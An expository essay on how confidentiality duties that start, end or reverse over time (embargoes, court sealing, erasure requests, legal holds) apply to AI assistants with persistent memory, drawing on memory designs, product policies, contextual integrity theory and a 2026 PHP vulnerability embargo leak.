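# Time-dependent confidentiality obligations for AI systems with persistent memory

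## Assistants that remember, and the duties that reach their memory

A duty of confidentiality obliges someone who has received information to keep it from others, or to use it only for the purpose it was given for. Many duties about information change with time. A company withholds its results until a set hour, then publishes them. A court seals a criminal record that was public the month before. A hospital keeps a complaint file for as long as the patient may sue. An employee asks an employer to erase something the employee once mentioned. Here, a timed duty is a duty to withhold, disclose, keep or erase information, where the duty starts, ends or reverses at a trigger. The trigger may be a date, event, request or order.

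People have long managed such duties with calendars and filing rooms, and forgetting has helped. A chatbot without memory hardly raises the problem, since each conversation starts from nothing. But many current assistants have persistent memory, which is information the system stores outside its model weights (the numbers fixed by training) and can use in later sessions. Such an assistant can learn a fact in January and bring it up in June, when the rule about that fact may have reversed. The system must also apply any order to withhold or erase information everywhere it stores that information, which is in more places than most users would guess.

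### How an assistant remembers

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for clients of the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) explain that telling an assistant something almost never changes the model itself. Instead, the application around the model saves notes and includes some of them with later messages. Loomba and Leong distinguish three things that people lump together as memory: what the model learned in training, the text available to it during the current interaction (its context), and what the application retains for future use.

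*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, divides the usual design into three phases. In the storage phase, the system splits a past dialogue into windows (a turn, a session or a topic), and a language model with a fixed instruction extracts the key facts from each window as memory entries. In the retrieval phase, the system forms a search query from a new question, using either the question itself or a few keywords. It then scores each stored entry by its similarity to the query and selects the K entries with the highest scores. In the last phase, the system adds those entries to the question, and the model answers using both.

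The similarity score usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on related subjects get similar lists, so a request can retrieve a note even when the two share no words.

Suppose that an employee of a hospital company writes to the company's assistant in February that new epilepsy medication rules out night shifts for a month. A few weeks later the remark may exist in most of these places:

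| Layer | What it may hold of the remark | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The message, word for word, with its date | The assistant searches old chats |
| Extracted facts | "Takes epilepsy medication; no night shifts" | A similarity search puts the fact into the prompt |
| Summaries | A profile of the employee with a line on health | The application adds the profile to new conversations |
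| Embeddings and indexes | Numbers computed from the fact or summary, with a pointer to the text | A match leads back to the text |
| Caches and backups | Recent prompts that contained the fact; copies for use after a failure | The system reuses the cached text, or an engineer restores the copy |
| Model weights | Normally nothing | Only if a developer trains a model on the chats |

A derived copy is something the system made from an original record, such as an extracted fact, summary, embedding, index entry or cached text. For example, the system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) keeps dated conversation logs alongside short facts that a language model updates every few sessions. After 50 new facts, it merges those that are close in meaning and in time. The merged fact keeps the identifiers of its originals, which makes it easier to trace. But one sentence may now contain information from several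 disclosures, and a duty to erase may apply to only one of them.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) uses the embedded summaries as an index to the original dialogue. A match on a summary of a few words returns the whole passage, so the system would retrieve the employee's full request about shifts, including the mention of medication.

Some research systems write memories into the model's weights during use. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can delete a fact from the weights the way they would delete a row from a database. What an application saves outside the model is at least in ordinary storage, where somebody can find it.

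Removing every copy of it is a separate task from finding it. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on agents with lasting state by the operations they cover. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting in only 66. Researchers who do build forgetting often lower a record's weight or delete one representation of it, while a summary made earlier survives. The retrieval rule above doesn't account for deletion requests either. The score sim(e, k) contains neither a date nor a permission, so the employee's remark scores the same the day after a request to erase it as the day before.

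### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can open a summary of what the system remembers, and some answers list the sources they drew on, but OpenAI acknowledges that neither the summary nor the list is complete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. To remove one remark completely, a user may have to check the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and every connected app, then wait for the deletion to take effect.

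ChatGPT also has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a piece of information but leaves the source in place. This is a mild form of suppression, which means keeping information in storage while preventing its retrieval or use. A hurried user could easily mistake the option for deletion. Chats can also influence a model's weights, since OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when a setting allows it. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business or healthcare workspaces.

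Anthropic has changed how deleting a conversation affects the memory of its assistant, Claude. Under the older design, which some enterprise customers still have, the system summarized a user's chats every 24 hours, and deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the newer design, which saves separate topics during the conversation. Each topic is a short file that users can read, edit or delete, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can now see more clearly what the system has stored, but deleting a conversation no longer automatically deletes the entries made from it.

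Claude also leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user opts in, and it never saves criminal history, even on request. These rules cover the memory files, but a conversation about a conviction can still remain in the chat history, which paying users can ask Claude to search.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, gives employers some control over its memories. Users can delete these memories, which include things Copilot has inferred from chats, such as a person's job role. Administrators can also search for and delete them in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, but they could not schedule their deletion. According to Microsoft's guidance from the preview period, if a company deletes Copilot chats after three months, the memories made from those chats remain. Legal holds (duties to preserve material for a legal case, which suspend ordinary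 deletion) did not cover the memories either, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), a May post by davidrobbins on Microsoft's security blog. By August, Microsoft was developing retention for Copilot memory and planned to release it in September (Microsoft, 2026).

So in all three products, a saved memory can last longer than the chat it came from. It is also hard to check later what happened to that memory. Microsoft said in the same preview guidance that its audit log did not record memory actions, and Anthropic does not log the edits that individual members of an organisation make to their memories.

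### A disclosure that does not end

Whether any of this breaches a confidence depends on more than how secret the information is. Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum developed, holds that privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of its setting, such as a clinic, a school or a workplace. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five parameters that a norm of this kind must specify:

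- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, for instance a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as "with consent" or "with notice"

On this view, a description that omits one of the five is incomplete and ambiguous. In the hospital example, the employee is both subject and sender, the recipient is whoever draws up the rota, the type is health information, and the principle is something like "for this month's shifts". Sending the same sentence to a promotion panel would break the norm. The US health privacy law HIPAA works somewhat like this, because it specifies who may receive which health information and what they may do with it.

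Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue against rules that consider only the type of information. They note that data brokers have for decades justified building files on people by pointing out that the records were public. The word "public" described the type of record, but not who was collecting it or on what terms.

Time fits most naturally into the transmission principle, rather than being a sixth parameter. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) documented how memory makes a difference there in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. They interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half of the participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis, such as to read a document word for word or to suggest only places a wheelchair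 can reach. They had disclosed the information for one task, but memory turned it into a fact available in every later conversation.

Seven of the 12 welcomed this because it spared them from explaining themselves again. But the assistants also brought remembered facts into conversations where participants had not supplied them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested drinking water in the evening, it also advised having the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even on evenings when no caregiver was there. When the same participant asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected, citing a diet plan from a separate set of conversations. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had listed them as working for organisations they had only asked about.

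The participants also had two recipients to think about, the assistant in the conversation and the company that stores the data. Six thought mainly about the assistant and found it easier to confide in an assistant than in people. Three thought mainly about the company and shared less. At the invented hospital, the second recipient is the employer, so an employee has more reason to be cautious.

Eight participants discussed one possible remedy, a switch on each message that tells the assistant whether to remember it, and four declined it. One of the four objected that nobody can define in advance when a fact will be relevant. Another participant preferred time limits. The assistant would forget details once a project was over and keep nothing beyond a year. This is effectively a timed duty, although the interviewer had first raised the idea of a chosen duration. Taheri and colleagues caution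 that their participants were few, experienced with technology and speaking from memory, so the interviews show how such drift happens and how people judge it, but not how common it is.

Many disclosures probably become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash et al., 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without a request from the user, and 28% contained personal data as European data protection law defines it. A label that depends on the user's decision when an entry is saved would therefore have missed nearly all of these entries.

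### Four items in one memory

From here on, the examples are four invented items, with dates that all fall in 2027. One assistant at the hospital company holds all four in a single memory shared by finance, recruitment, the legal department and ordinary staff. The company built this memory itself, as it could hardly have bought one ready-made. Anthropic does not offer Claude's memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer form of memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using it.

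Item A is the company's quarterly results. They are under embargo, a duty to hold back information until a stated date or event. The embargo ends at 07:00 on 3 March, and the label "confidential" is wrong from then on. If the assistant still followed the label, it would refuse to give a nurse figures that any investor can read.

Item B concerns a job applicant's conviction, which the assistant read about in public court records in January. On 1 June, a court seals the record, closing it to most people without destroying it. The label "confidential" is wrong in the spring because anyone can still look up the conviction, and "public", though correct in January, is wrong from 1 June.

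The legal department supplied item C, the file on a patient's complaint, which the company keeps in case the patient sues. The file is always confidential, but its confidentiality is not a reason to delete it when the company's grounds for keeping it expire.

Item D is the remark about epilepsy medication. On 10 May, the employee asks the company to erase it. If the company has to grant the request, it would be wrong from then on to keep the remark and treat it as "confidential", because the employee wants the company to stop holding it at all. By that date, the remark may be stored in every layer of the assistant's memory except the weights.

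## The parts of a duty that changes with time

The label "confidential" falls short for all four items because it records only one part of a duty. To act correctly on a given day, the assistant needs eight: the information covered, who owes the duty, to whom they owe it, what it requires (withholding, disclosing, keeping or erasing), its start, its end, the trigger that changes it, and any exceptions. Suppose that the sealing order binds the hospital company, that the employee's request is valid, and that the company must erase the complaint file once it has no grounds to keep it. The parts are then as follows:

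| Part | A: results | B: conviction | C: complaint file | D: medication remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Unpublished figures and anything that reveals them | The conviction and its details | The whole file | The remark and every derived copy |
| Owed by | The company and staff who know the figures | The company | The company | The company |
| Owed to | Investors | The applicant | The patient, and any court that hears the case | The employee |
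| Requires | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold throughout; keep, then erase | Erase |
| Start | When the figures first exist | 1 June | When the complaint arrives | 10 May |
| End | 07:00 on 3 March | No date set | Keeping ends when the grounds for it expire | When no copy remains |
| Trigger | A date and time | A court order | Expiry of the grounds, or a lawsuit | A request |
| Exceptions | Staff preparing the results | People whom the law still lets see it | Staff handling the complaint; a legal hold | A legal reason to keep it |

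The company owes the applicant a duty to withhold the conviction from its own recruiters. A system that recorded only the people it must refuse would have no record of who is entitled to complain about a breach.

The people in the table can also change while the rule stays the same. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that privacy laws usually refer to people by role, and people move in and out of roles. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law, a bank must send people a privacy notice when they become customers and at least once a year until they stop being customers. Similarly, an accountant who moves from finance to recruitment in February loses access to item A, so the assistant has to check roles on the day of each request.

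How somebody can break a duty depends partly on what it requires. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), a paper on writing legal norms in logic, uses the terms maintenance obligation and achievement obligation. A maintenance obligation must hold throughout a period, so a single slip breaks it. Withholding and keeping are maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation requires someone to do something at least once, such as publish a report. Without a deadline, it is hard to say on any particular day that they have failed. Erasing has features of both, because a company that erases the remark in May must also keep it erased, and restoring it from a backup in July would undo the erasure.

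People who want the past forgotten may also want different things done. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar, asks advocates of a right to be forgotten to say whether they favour a broad right to have data deleted in due time, under the individual's control, or a narrower right to a "clean slate" in particular contexts. The applicant might be content with a clean slate, in which recruiters never see the conviction, but the employee wants the remark deleted.

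### Four ways a duty changes

A duty lapses when it ends and nothing replaces it. From 07:00 on 3 March, the assistant may give the results to anyone who asks, but it does not have to announce them.

A duty begins late when the holder already has the information and has been free to use it, as in items B and D. By 1 June the assistant may have mentioned the conviction to several recruiters and written it into summaries, before anyone had a reason to track who had heard it.

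A suspension pauses a duty without ending it. If the patient sues, a legal hold stops the company from erasing item C, even after the ordinary retention period expires. When the hold ends, the duty to erase applies again. A system that had replaced "erase on 1 September" with "keep" would no longer have the instruction it needs.

A duty reverses when its opposite replaces it. The company must keep item C while it has grounds to, then must erase it. Doing nothing after a reversal is a breach, though it would be safe if the duty had only lapsed. The same moment can affect parties differently. If securities law requires the company to publish at 07:00 on 3 March, the company's duty reverses at that moment, while the assistant's only lapses.

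### When time is only one consideration

All these changes happen at an identifiable moment, even if nobody can predict it, but time can also matter more gradually. Lawyers who write about the right to be forgotten, a person's right to have information about them removed or its use limited, distinguish two roles for time. It can mark the moment when the grounds for keeping data no longer hold and the data should be erased. It can also be a factor in weighing competing interests, strengthening either the request to forget or the case against it. They consider this second role less well understood.

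Weber (2011), in *The Right to Be Forgotten*, gives the basic intuition that personal interests become more likely to outweigh public ones as information ages. Sartor (2014), in *The Right to be Forgotten*, develops this into a model of how the interests in privacy and publicity change over time. The "reversal-time" is the first moment when the interest in privacy, which started out weaker, becomes stronger than the interest in publicity. From then on, it may be unlawful to keep offering the public information that was lawfully published. Sartor distinguishes several possible trends, and in some cases the balance may never reverse.

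Could the assistant follow a duty of this kind without a human decision? Suppose the court never seals item B, the conviction is nine years old, and a recruiter asks about it in November. The assistant could easily find where the two curves cross if someone supplied them, but drawing them is difficult. It would first have to choose which date to count from, and two accurate dates can support opposite conclusions. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk v. Austria* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights faulted Austrian courts for stressing how long ago a man was convicted while paying little attention to his having been released only weeks before.

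The importance of an old fact can also change abruptly. A fraud conviction from nine years ago may matter little when someone applies to be a gardener, and a great deal when the same person applies to run a hospital's payroll. A language model can read the file and give an opinion, perhaps a sensible one, but that opinion would itself decide whose interest should prevail, and neither the applicant nor the company could check it against a date or an order. A rule such as "ignore convictions older than seven years" is easy for a machine to follow because a person has already weighed the interests and set a time limit.

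In *The right to be forgotten* (2015), Sartor argues that people in the European Union should be able to ask a competent authority for an injunction to remove their data or limit its distribution when the balance of interests no longer justifies unrestricted publication online. The authority weighs the interests and gives the data holder a dated order. Sartor also warns that sanctions may lead publishers to remove information too early, which would harm journalism. A company that feared fines for keeping data might likewise set its assistant to delete early, and lose a complaint file that a patient needed.

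The assistant can notice that a fact is getting old, schedule a review and gather the relevant circumstances. Someone with authority over the matter still has to decide whether the duty has changed, unless they have already set a rule. What the assistant should do in the meantime depends on the setting, because a few days' silence about an old conviction would do a recruiter little harm but could lose a reporter the story.

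### Conditions on the past and the future

Once somebody has settled such a rule, a machine needs a precise version of it. Contextual integrity can accommodate the rule in its transmission principle. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses part of the theory in logic. Its norms cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what its subject and users have done before and will do afterwards. A positive norm permits a transmission if a condition holds, while a negative norm forbids it unless a condition holds.

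Datta and colleagues explain that a transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. For example, HIPAA has a positive norm that permits a hospital to disclose health information for treatment. But it also has a negative norm that requires the patient's authorization for psychotherapy notes, except when the therapist who wrote them uses them for treatment. So even if the assistant finds a rule that allows a disclosure, it must also check the negative norms that apply.

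A requirement about the past can be called a provision, and a requirement about the future an obligation. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act contains a provision in this sense. Before a bank shares a consumer's nonpublic information with an unaffiliated company, it must have offered the consumer a chance to opt out, and the consumer must not have opted out. HIPAA's rules on hospital directories contain an obligation. If a patient arrives in a coma, the hospital may list them without first offering an opt-out, but it must inform them and offer one when that becomes practicable. The law sets no date for this because nobody knows when the patient will wake up.

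Some conditions can be met either before or after the act they apply to. In *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Datta (2018) gives the example of a bank that must notify consumers when it shares their information, but may do so before or after sharing it. An observer who sees no notice at the moment of sharing cannot yet say that the bank has broken the rule.

Three of the four items fit this pattern well. Item A carries a provision that allows disclosure only if the release has happened, and item B carries one that allows it only if no court has sealed the record. Item D carries an obligation, since the company received the remark subject to a duty to erase it on request. Item C fits less well because these norms attach conditions to a transmission, and the duty to preserve a file for a court doesn't come from the terms on which the patient complained.

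Barth and colleagues also introduced the notions of weak and strong compliance. An act is weakly compliant if it breaks no present condition, and strongly compliant if the actor can also still meet all the future duties. In *Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury (2013) turns these into tests that take a policy, a log of past events and a proposed act. The test for weak compliance replaces each condition about the future with "true", then checks that the remaining policy holds at every point of the log, including the new act. The test for strong compliance checks whether the log has at least one possible continuation in which the full policy holds throughout.

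Suppose the company may send item C to an outside adviser, provided the adviser erases the copy within 30 days. A legal hold already forbids anyone to erase any copy of the item. Sending it breaks no present condition, so it is weakly compliant. But it isn't strongly compliant, because the adviser will have to break either the 30-day rule or the hold. An assistant that checked only whether it could send the item today would create a duty to erase that the adviser couldn't meet without breaking the hold.

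A strongly compliant act can still turn out badly, since strong compliance requires only one acceptable future. If the hold arrives a week after the assistant sends the file, sending it was still strongly compliant, because at the time there was a possible future without a lawsuit in which the adviser erased the copy on schedule.

Strong compliance is also much harder to check. Barth and colleagues defined both notions in a simple logic that cannot practically express the whole of HIPAA. *Privacy promises that can be kept* (Chowdhury, Gampe and colleagues, 2013) uses a richer language that can. It proves that a program can check weak compliance in this language, but that strong compliance is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore analyse the policy in advance. If every weakly compliant act under a policy is also strongly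 compliant, checking the present conditions is enough. Whether a policy has this property is also undecidable in general, but they verified it for an interpretation of the HIPAA Privacy Rule with a partly automated method. A company could similarly look for conflicts between its erasure and preservation rules before an assistant starts to follow them.

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) gives the same terms other meanings, neither of which concerns future duties. In that paper, an act is weakly compliant if the policy does not forbid it and strongly compliant if the policy expressly permits it.

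### When the norm itself changes

A logic of this kind can handle rules that mention time, but it helps less when the rules themselves change. Social norms change constantly, while a contextual integrity analysis uses a snapshot of them, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) point out in *Position*. One might object that this makes the theory a poor basis for timed duties.

The objection has little force for item A. "Withhold the results until 07:00 on 3 March" is the same norm in February and April, and a snapshot of it includes the time it expires. The objection is stronger for item B. If people came to think over several years that employers should ignore minor convictions, an assistant that still applied the norms of 2027 would act wrongly even if every fact in its memory were up to date.

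Contextual integrity has a procedure for examining new practices. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, when a flow of information breaks an established norm, the analyst asks who gains and loses, how the flow affects values such as justice and fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* adds the case where no norm covers the flow, which it calls a lacuna. This may often be the case when an assistant carries a remark from one conversation into an unrelated one months later. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, by Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe, combines the theory with a framework for studying how communities govern shared knowledge, partly to understand what makes privacy norms change.

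These methods can help people revise a norm, but an assistant cannot use them to determine when the old norm stopped applying. Someone has to repeat the analysis from time to time and enter the result as a new rule with a start date. The snapshot is then a reasonable tool, if it has a date and somebody is responsible for replacing it.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to treating statutes as privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but can still violate the stranger's privacy. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and found that eight replaced its idea of appropriate flow with something else, such as leakage of sensitive data or breach of regulations. For item B, a correct legal calendar is therefore not enough. Even while the record is public, the assistant may be wrong to mention the conviction to the applicant's future colleagues.

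### An order that arrives late

So far, the assistant has known about each change when it happened. Now suppose the court seals item B on 1 June. On 2 June a recruiter asks about the applicant, and the assistant discloses the conviction. The assistant doesn't learn of the sealing order until 4 June.

Describing this correctly requires both the valid time, when a fact or rule holds in the world, and the recorded time, when the system learned of it. The sealing has a valid time starting on 1 June and a recorded time of 4 June. Someone reviewing the disclosure on 5 June would find that the record was under seal when the assistant disclosed it, although the assistant's memory at that moment showed it as public.

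A system that stores only one date misrepresents part of what happened. If it keeps only 1 June, the assistant appears to have knowingly disclosed a sealed record. If it keeps only 4 June, the disclosure appears to have come before the sealing, so there appears to have been no breach. Some databases keep both dates so that a later reader can reconstruct what was true and what the system had recorded.

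Whether there was a breach depends on valid time. The order was in force on 2 June, and the assistant disclosed what it covered. Blame depends largely on recorded time and on what the company could have found out. Chowdhury makes a related point that when somebody fails to meet an obligation, existing checkers report a violation but cannot tell whether the person lacked diligence or the policy made the duty impossible. Chowdhury argues that it is desirable to know the policy allowed people to comply before punishing them for such a failure. Penalties can be large, as when US authorities fined Cignet Health Center $1.3 million over 41 violations of a HIPAA rule on giving patients access to their records.

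The late order adds ignorance as another possible explanation. The company could have complied on 2 June simply by saying nothing, so the duty was not impossible. Whether the company was diligent depends on how the order travelled:

- If the court notified the legal department on 1 June and nobody updated the assistant, the company knew of the order and is to blame for the delay.
- If a search of the court's records on 2 June would have shown the change, the company is open to criticism for letting the assistant rely on what it had read in January.
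- If nobody outside the court could have learned of the order before 4 June, there was a breach, but it is hard to see whom at the company to blame.

An investigator could begin by replaying the decision with only the information recorded by 2 June. If the disclosure would still have been wrong, the late order does not excuse it. If it would have been correct, the investigator should look at how orders reach the assistant.

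Breaching a duty can also create new ones, which logicians call contrary-to-duty or compensatory obligations. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* uses a privacy statute to argue that standard temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, represents these obligations badly. Alechina and Dastani (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the problem is a naive translation that treats "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". In their example, an organisation breaks a ban on collecting personal information and later compensates for each violation, but never breaks a separate ban on collecting medical information.

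From 4 June, the assistant must stop disclosing the conviction, and the company would reasonably be expected to tell the recruiter to disregard it. That may limit the harm, but it does not necessarily compensate legally for the breach. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* allows for duties that respond to a violation without doing so.

A truly retroactive order would be different. Suppose the court first makes the order on 4 June but declares that it applies from 1 June. The company could not have found the order on 2 June, because it did not yet exist. A database can easily store a valid time that starts before the rule existed, but on 4 June nobody can fulfil a duty to have withheld the conviction on 2 June. In the terms of strong compliance, every possible continuation of the log already contains the disclosure.

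A retroactive rule can still change how people classify the earlier act and what they must do next. It can require the company to answer questions about 2 June as if the record had been sealed then, correct the recruiter's notes, and reconsider a rejection based on the conviction. A legislature might also decide who bears the loss by making the company compensate the applicant even if the company was not at fault. But the order cannot show that the assistant or anyone else acted carelessly on 2 June.

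To defend itself on that point, the company needs evidence of what information the assistant had at the time, but a full copy of the assistant's memory would preserve the record of a conviction that the court has closed. A log entry with a case identifier, the status "public" and the two dates would give an investigator most of what they need without describing the offence.

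## Embargoes: holding back a known fact until a date or an event

Item A looks like the easiest of the four, since everyone at the hospital company knows in February what should happen in March. The company has already decided to publish its results, and the embargo only sets when people may learn them. A permanent secret, such as the formula for an industrial process, has no planned release. An embargo also differs from a fixed-term non-disclosure agreement. When a two-year agreement expires, the recipient is free to speak, but nobody has promised to publish anything, and trade-secret law may still protect the information. An assistant can reasonably stay quiet after such an agreement expires, but staying quiet after an embargo ends would withhold something that anyone can look up.

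### What ends the duty, and whether it covers use

Science journalism, software security and securities law all have embargoes. They differ in what ends the duty of confidentiality and in whether people who know the fact may act on it before it is public.

| Form | What ends the duty | May people use the information first? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal and press embargoes | A stated hour, or an earlier decision by the publisher to lift the embargo | Yes, to prepare a story |
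| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Release of the fix, or a deadline if no fix appears | Yes, to build and test a fix, but usually not to ship it |
| Inside information | Publication that reaches the market | Not to trade, or to advise others to trade |

Journals send reporters papers before publication so that they can prepare their coverage. The *Nature* journals let reporters show an embargoed paper to independent specialists for comment, provided the specialists keep it confidential. Such an embargo depends mostly on agreement, and a reporter who receives an unrequested email headed "embargoed" may not have agreed to anything. The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is losing early access.

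In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately, and everyone waits to publish until a fix is ready. Because an open-ended wait could leave users exposed for years, some participants set limits. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes after 90 days even if no fix exists. Linux distributors can get early notice through a private mailing list, which allows at most 14 days of secrecy. They may use this information for little other than preparing fixes for their own users.

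Securities law sets the strictest limits on use. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, inside information is precise, unpublished information about a company or its securities that would probably move prices significantly if it became public. Someone who has it may not trade on it, recommend that others trade, or pass it on outside the normal course of their work. The company must publish the information as soon as possible and may delay only under certain conditions, including that it can keep the information confidential.

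The ban on use matters for an assistant that gives advice. Suppose someone in finance asks in February whether this is a good week for the company to buy back shares. The assistant has read the results, which are poor, and recommends waiting until after 3 March. The reply contains no figures, so a filter that searched for them would let it through, but the assistant has used the results to advise on a trade.

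The two bans can also end at different times. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a director ordered shares just after the company announced a large ore discovery to the press. A US appeals court held that the director should have waited until the news could reasonably have reached the most widely used financial news service. So at one minute past seven on 3 March, the assistant may tell an employee what the profit was, but it shouldn't assume that the employee may trade yet.

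### When the plan for item A changes

The entry "07:00 on 3 March" is incomplete without a time zone. If the company means New York time but the server reads the entry as UTC, the reference time that many servers use, it will release the results at 02:00 in New York, five hours early. If the company means London time but the server assumes New York time, the assistant will refuse to discuss published results until noon in London. Releasing results early is usually worse, because nobody can take the figures back, so an assistant that finds no time zone should wait until the later of the possible times and ask someone in the meantime.

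Suppose that the auditors find an error on 2 March and the board moves the release to 07:00 New York time on 17 March. An assistant that has only the old date stored will give out figures that are both secret and wrong. Encryption set to unlock at a fixed time would have the same weakness. An assistant that waits for the official release handles the postponement correctly, but a broken news feed could keep it waiting for weeks. The company should therefore require both that the hour has passed and that the figures have been published, and have the system alert a person if the hour passes without a release. The postponement also changes the release time in UTC from 12:00 to 11:00, because New York moves its clocks forward on 14 March. Someone who changed only the day in an entry stored in UTC would keep the embargo in place an hour too long.

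The postponement may itself be inside information until the company announces it. If a nurse asks on the evening of 2 March whether the results are still coming out tomorrow, "yes" would be false and "no" would disclose the delay. The assistant can say that it doesn't discuss the timetable. But this works only if it always answers that way, as explained below.

A partial release is harder to handle, because publishing one figure can make another more sensitive. Suppose the company announces in mid-February that quarterly revenue was $200 million but withholds the profit. The assistant may now repeat the revenue figure, but if it also tells an employee that total costs were $188 million, the employee can work out that the profit was $12 million. Before the announcement, the cost figure alone would have revealed much less. The file may also contain results for individual hospitals that the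 company never publishes, even after 3 March. A single embargo date on the whole file would release those too, so the assistant needs to compare what it is about to say with what the company has published.

### When someone else publishes first

In October 2026, leaks broke an embargo on a class of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The flaws could allow an attacker without an account to run code on a server. The security firm Calif found them on 11 August, and OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, found them independently in the following weeks, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). The finders and PHP's maintainers had planned to release a fix on Thursday 22 October.

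On Tuesday 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the identifiers of the two flaws. According to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026), the user also wrote that the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5 and could let attackers take over servers. The post gave the wrong severity score, 10.0 instead of the PHP team's 9.2, but it still showed people where to look. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to write exploits. The maintainers brought the release forward to 14:00 GMT on Wednesday.

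The user later said they had not known about the disclosure restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. If that is true, the person who set off the embargo's collapse may never have agreed to it.

Two organisations that did know about it then made matters worse. Calif accidentally published a video of a working exploit and quickly deleted it, but copies had already spread. At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the new release time, the software distributor Chainguard published images containing the fix. It had received the fix early so that its customers could update at the moment of disclosure. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, objected that any attacker could now study the fix while every other user still waited for it.

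Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. If attackers already knew about the flaw, Lorenc's case is stronger than it looks, because waiting left Chainguard's customers exposed without protecting anyone from those attackers.

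Even so, Chainguard wasn't the right party to decide. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. Lorenc relied on those conditions, but they allowed the maintainers to release the fix to everyone at once. Evidence of attacks gave Chainguard an urgent reason to contact the maintainers. By acting alone, it protected its own customers at some risk to everyone else.

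The embargo also followed a much longer delay. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to run code remotely, the developers disagreed about the remedy, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. How much damage the leak did is still in dispute. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

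Item A could go the same way. Suppose that on the evening of 2 March an anonymous post says, correctly, that the company's profit has fallen by 40%. An employee pastes the post into a chat and asks whether it is true. One might argue that the assistant can now answer:

1. The embargo exists only to keep the results from the public until the release.
2. The results are now public.
3. Repeating public information cannot cause the harm that the embargo was meant to prevent.
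4. So the assistant no longer has a duty to withhold the results.

An embargo often coincides with other duties, so information may remain restricted after the embargo ends. Staff who know a company's unpublished results may have signed confidentiality agreements, and the ban on trading on those results has its own end point. If the results mentioned an identifiable patient's lawsuit, the company would still owe that patient confidentiality after publishing them.

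The argument depends largely on what "public" means in the second premise. A post that a few hundred people have seen hasn't informed the market, and it gives only one figure from a long report. Chainguard's images were public in that anyone could download them, but only someone skilled at reverse engineering software could learn much from them. A leak can spread so widely that the information really is public, as when every major newspaper prints the full results, but an assistant is poorly placed to judge when that has happened.

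The third premise does not account for the value of confirmation. Before the assistant answers, the post is only a rumour, and readers may give it little weight. Once a system that has read the accounts confirms the rumour, it becomes reliable enough to trade on. The assistant also cannot safely deny only the false rumours, because its silence about the others would then confirm them.

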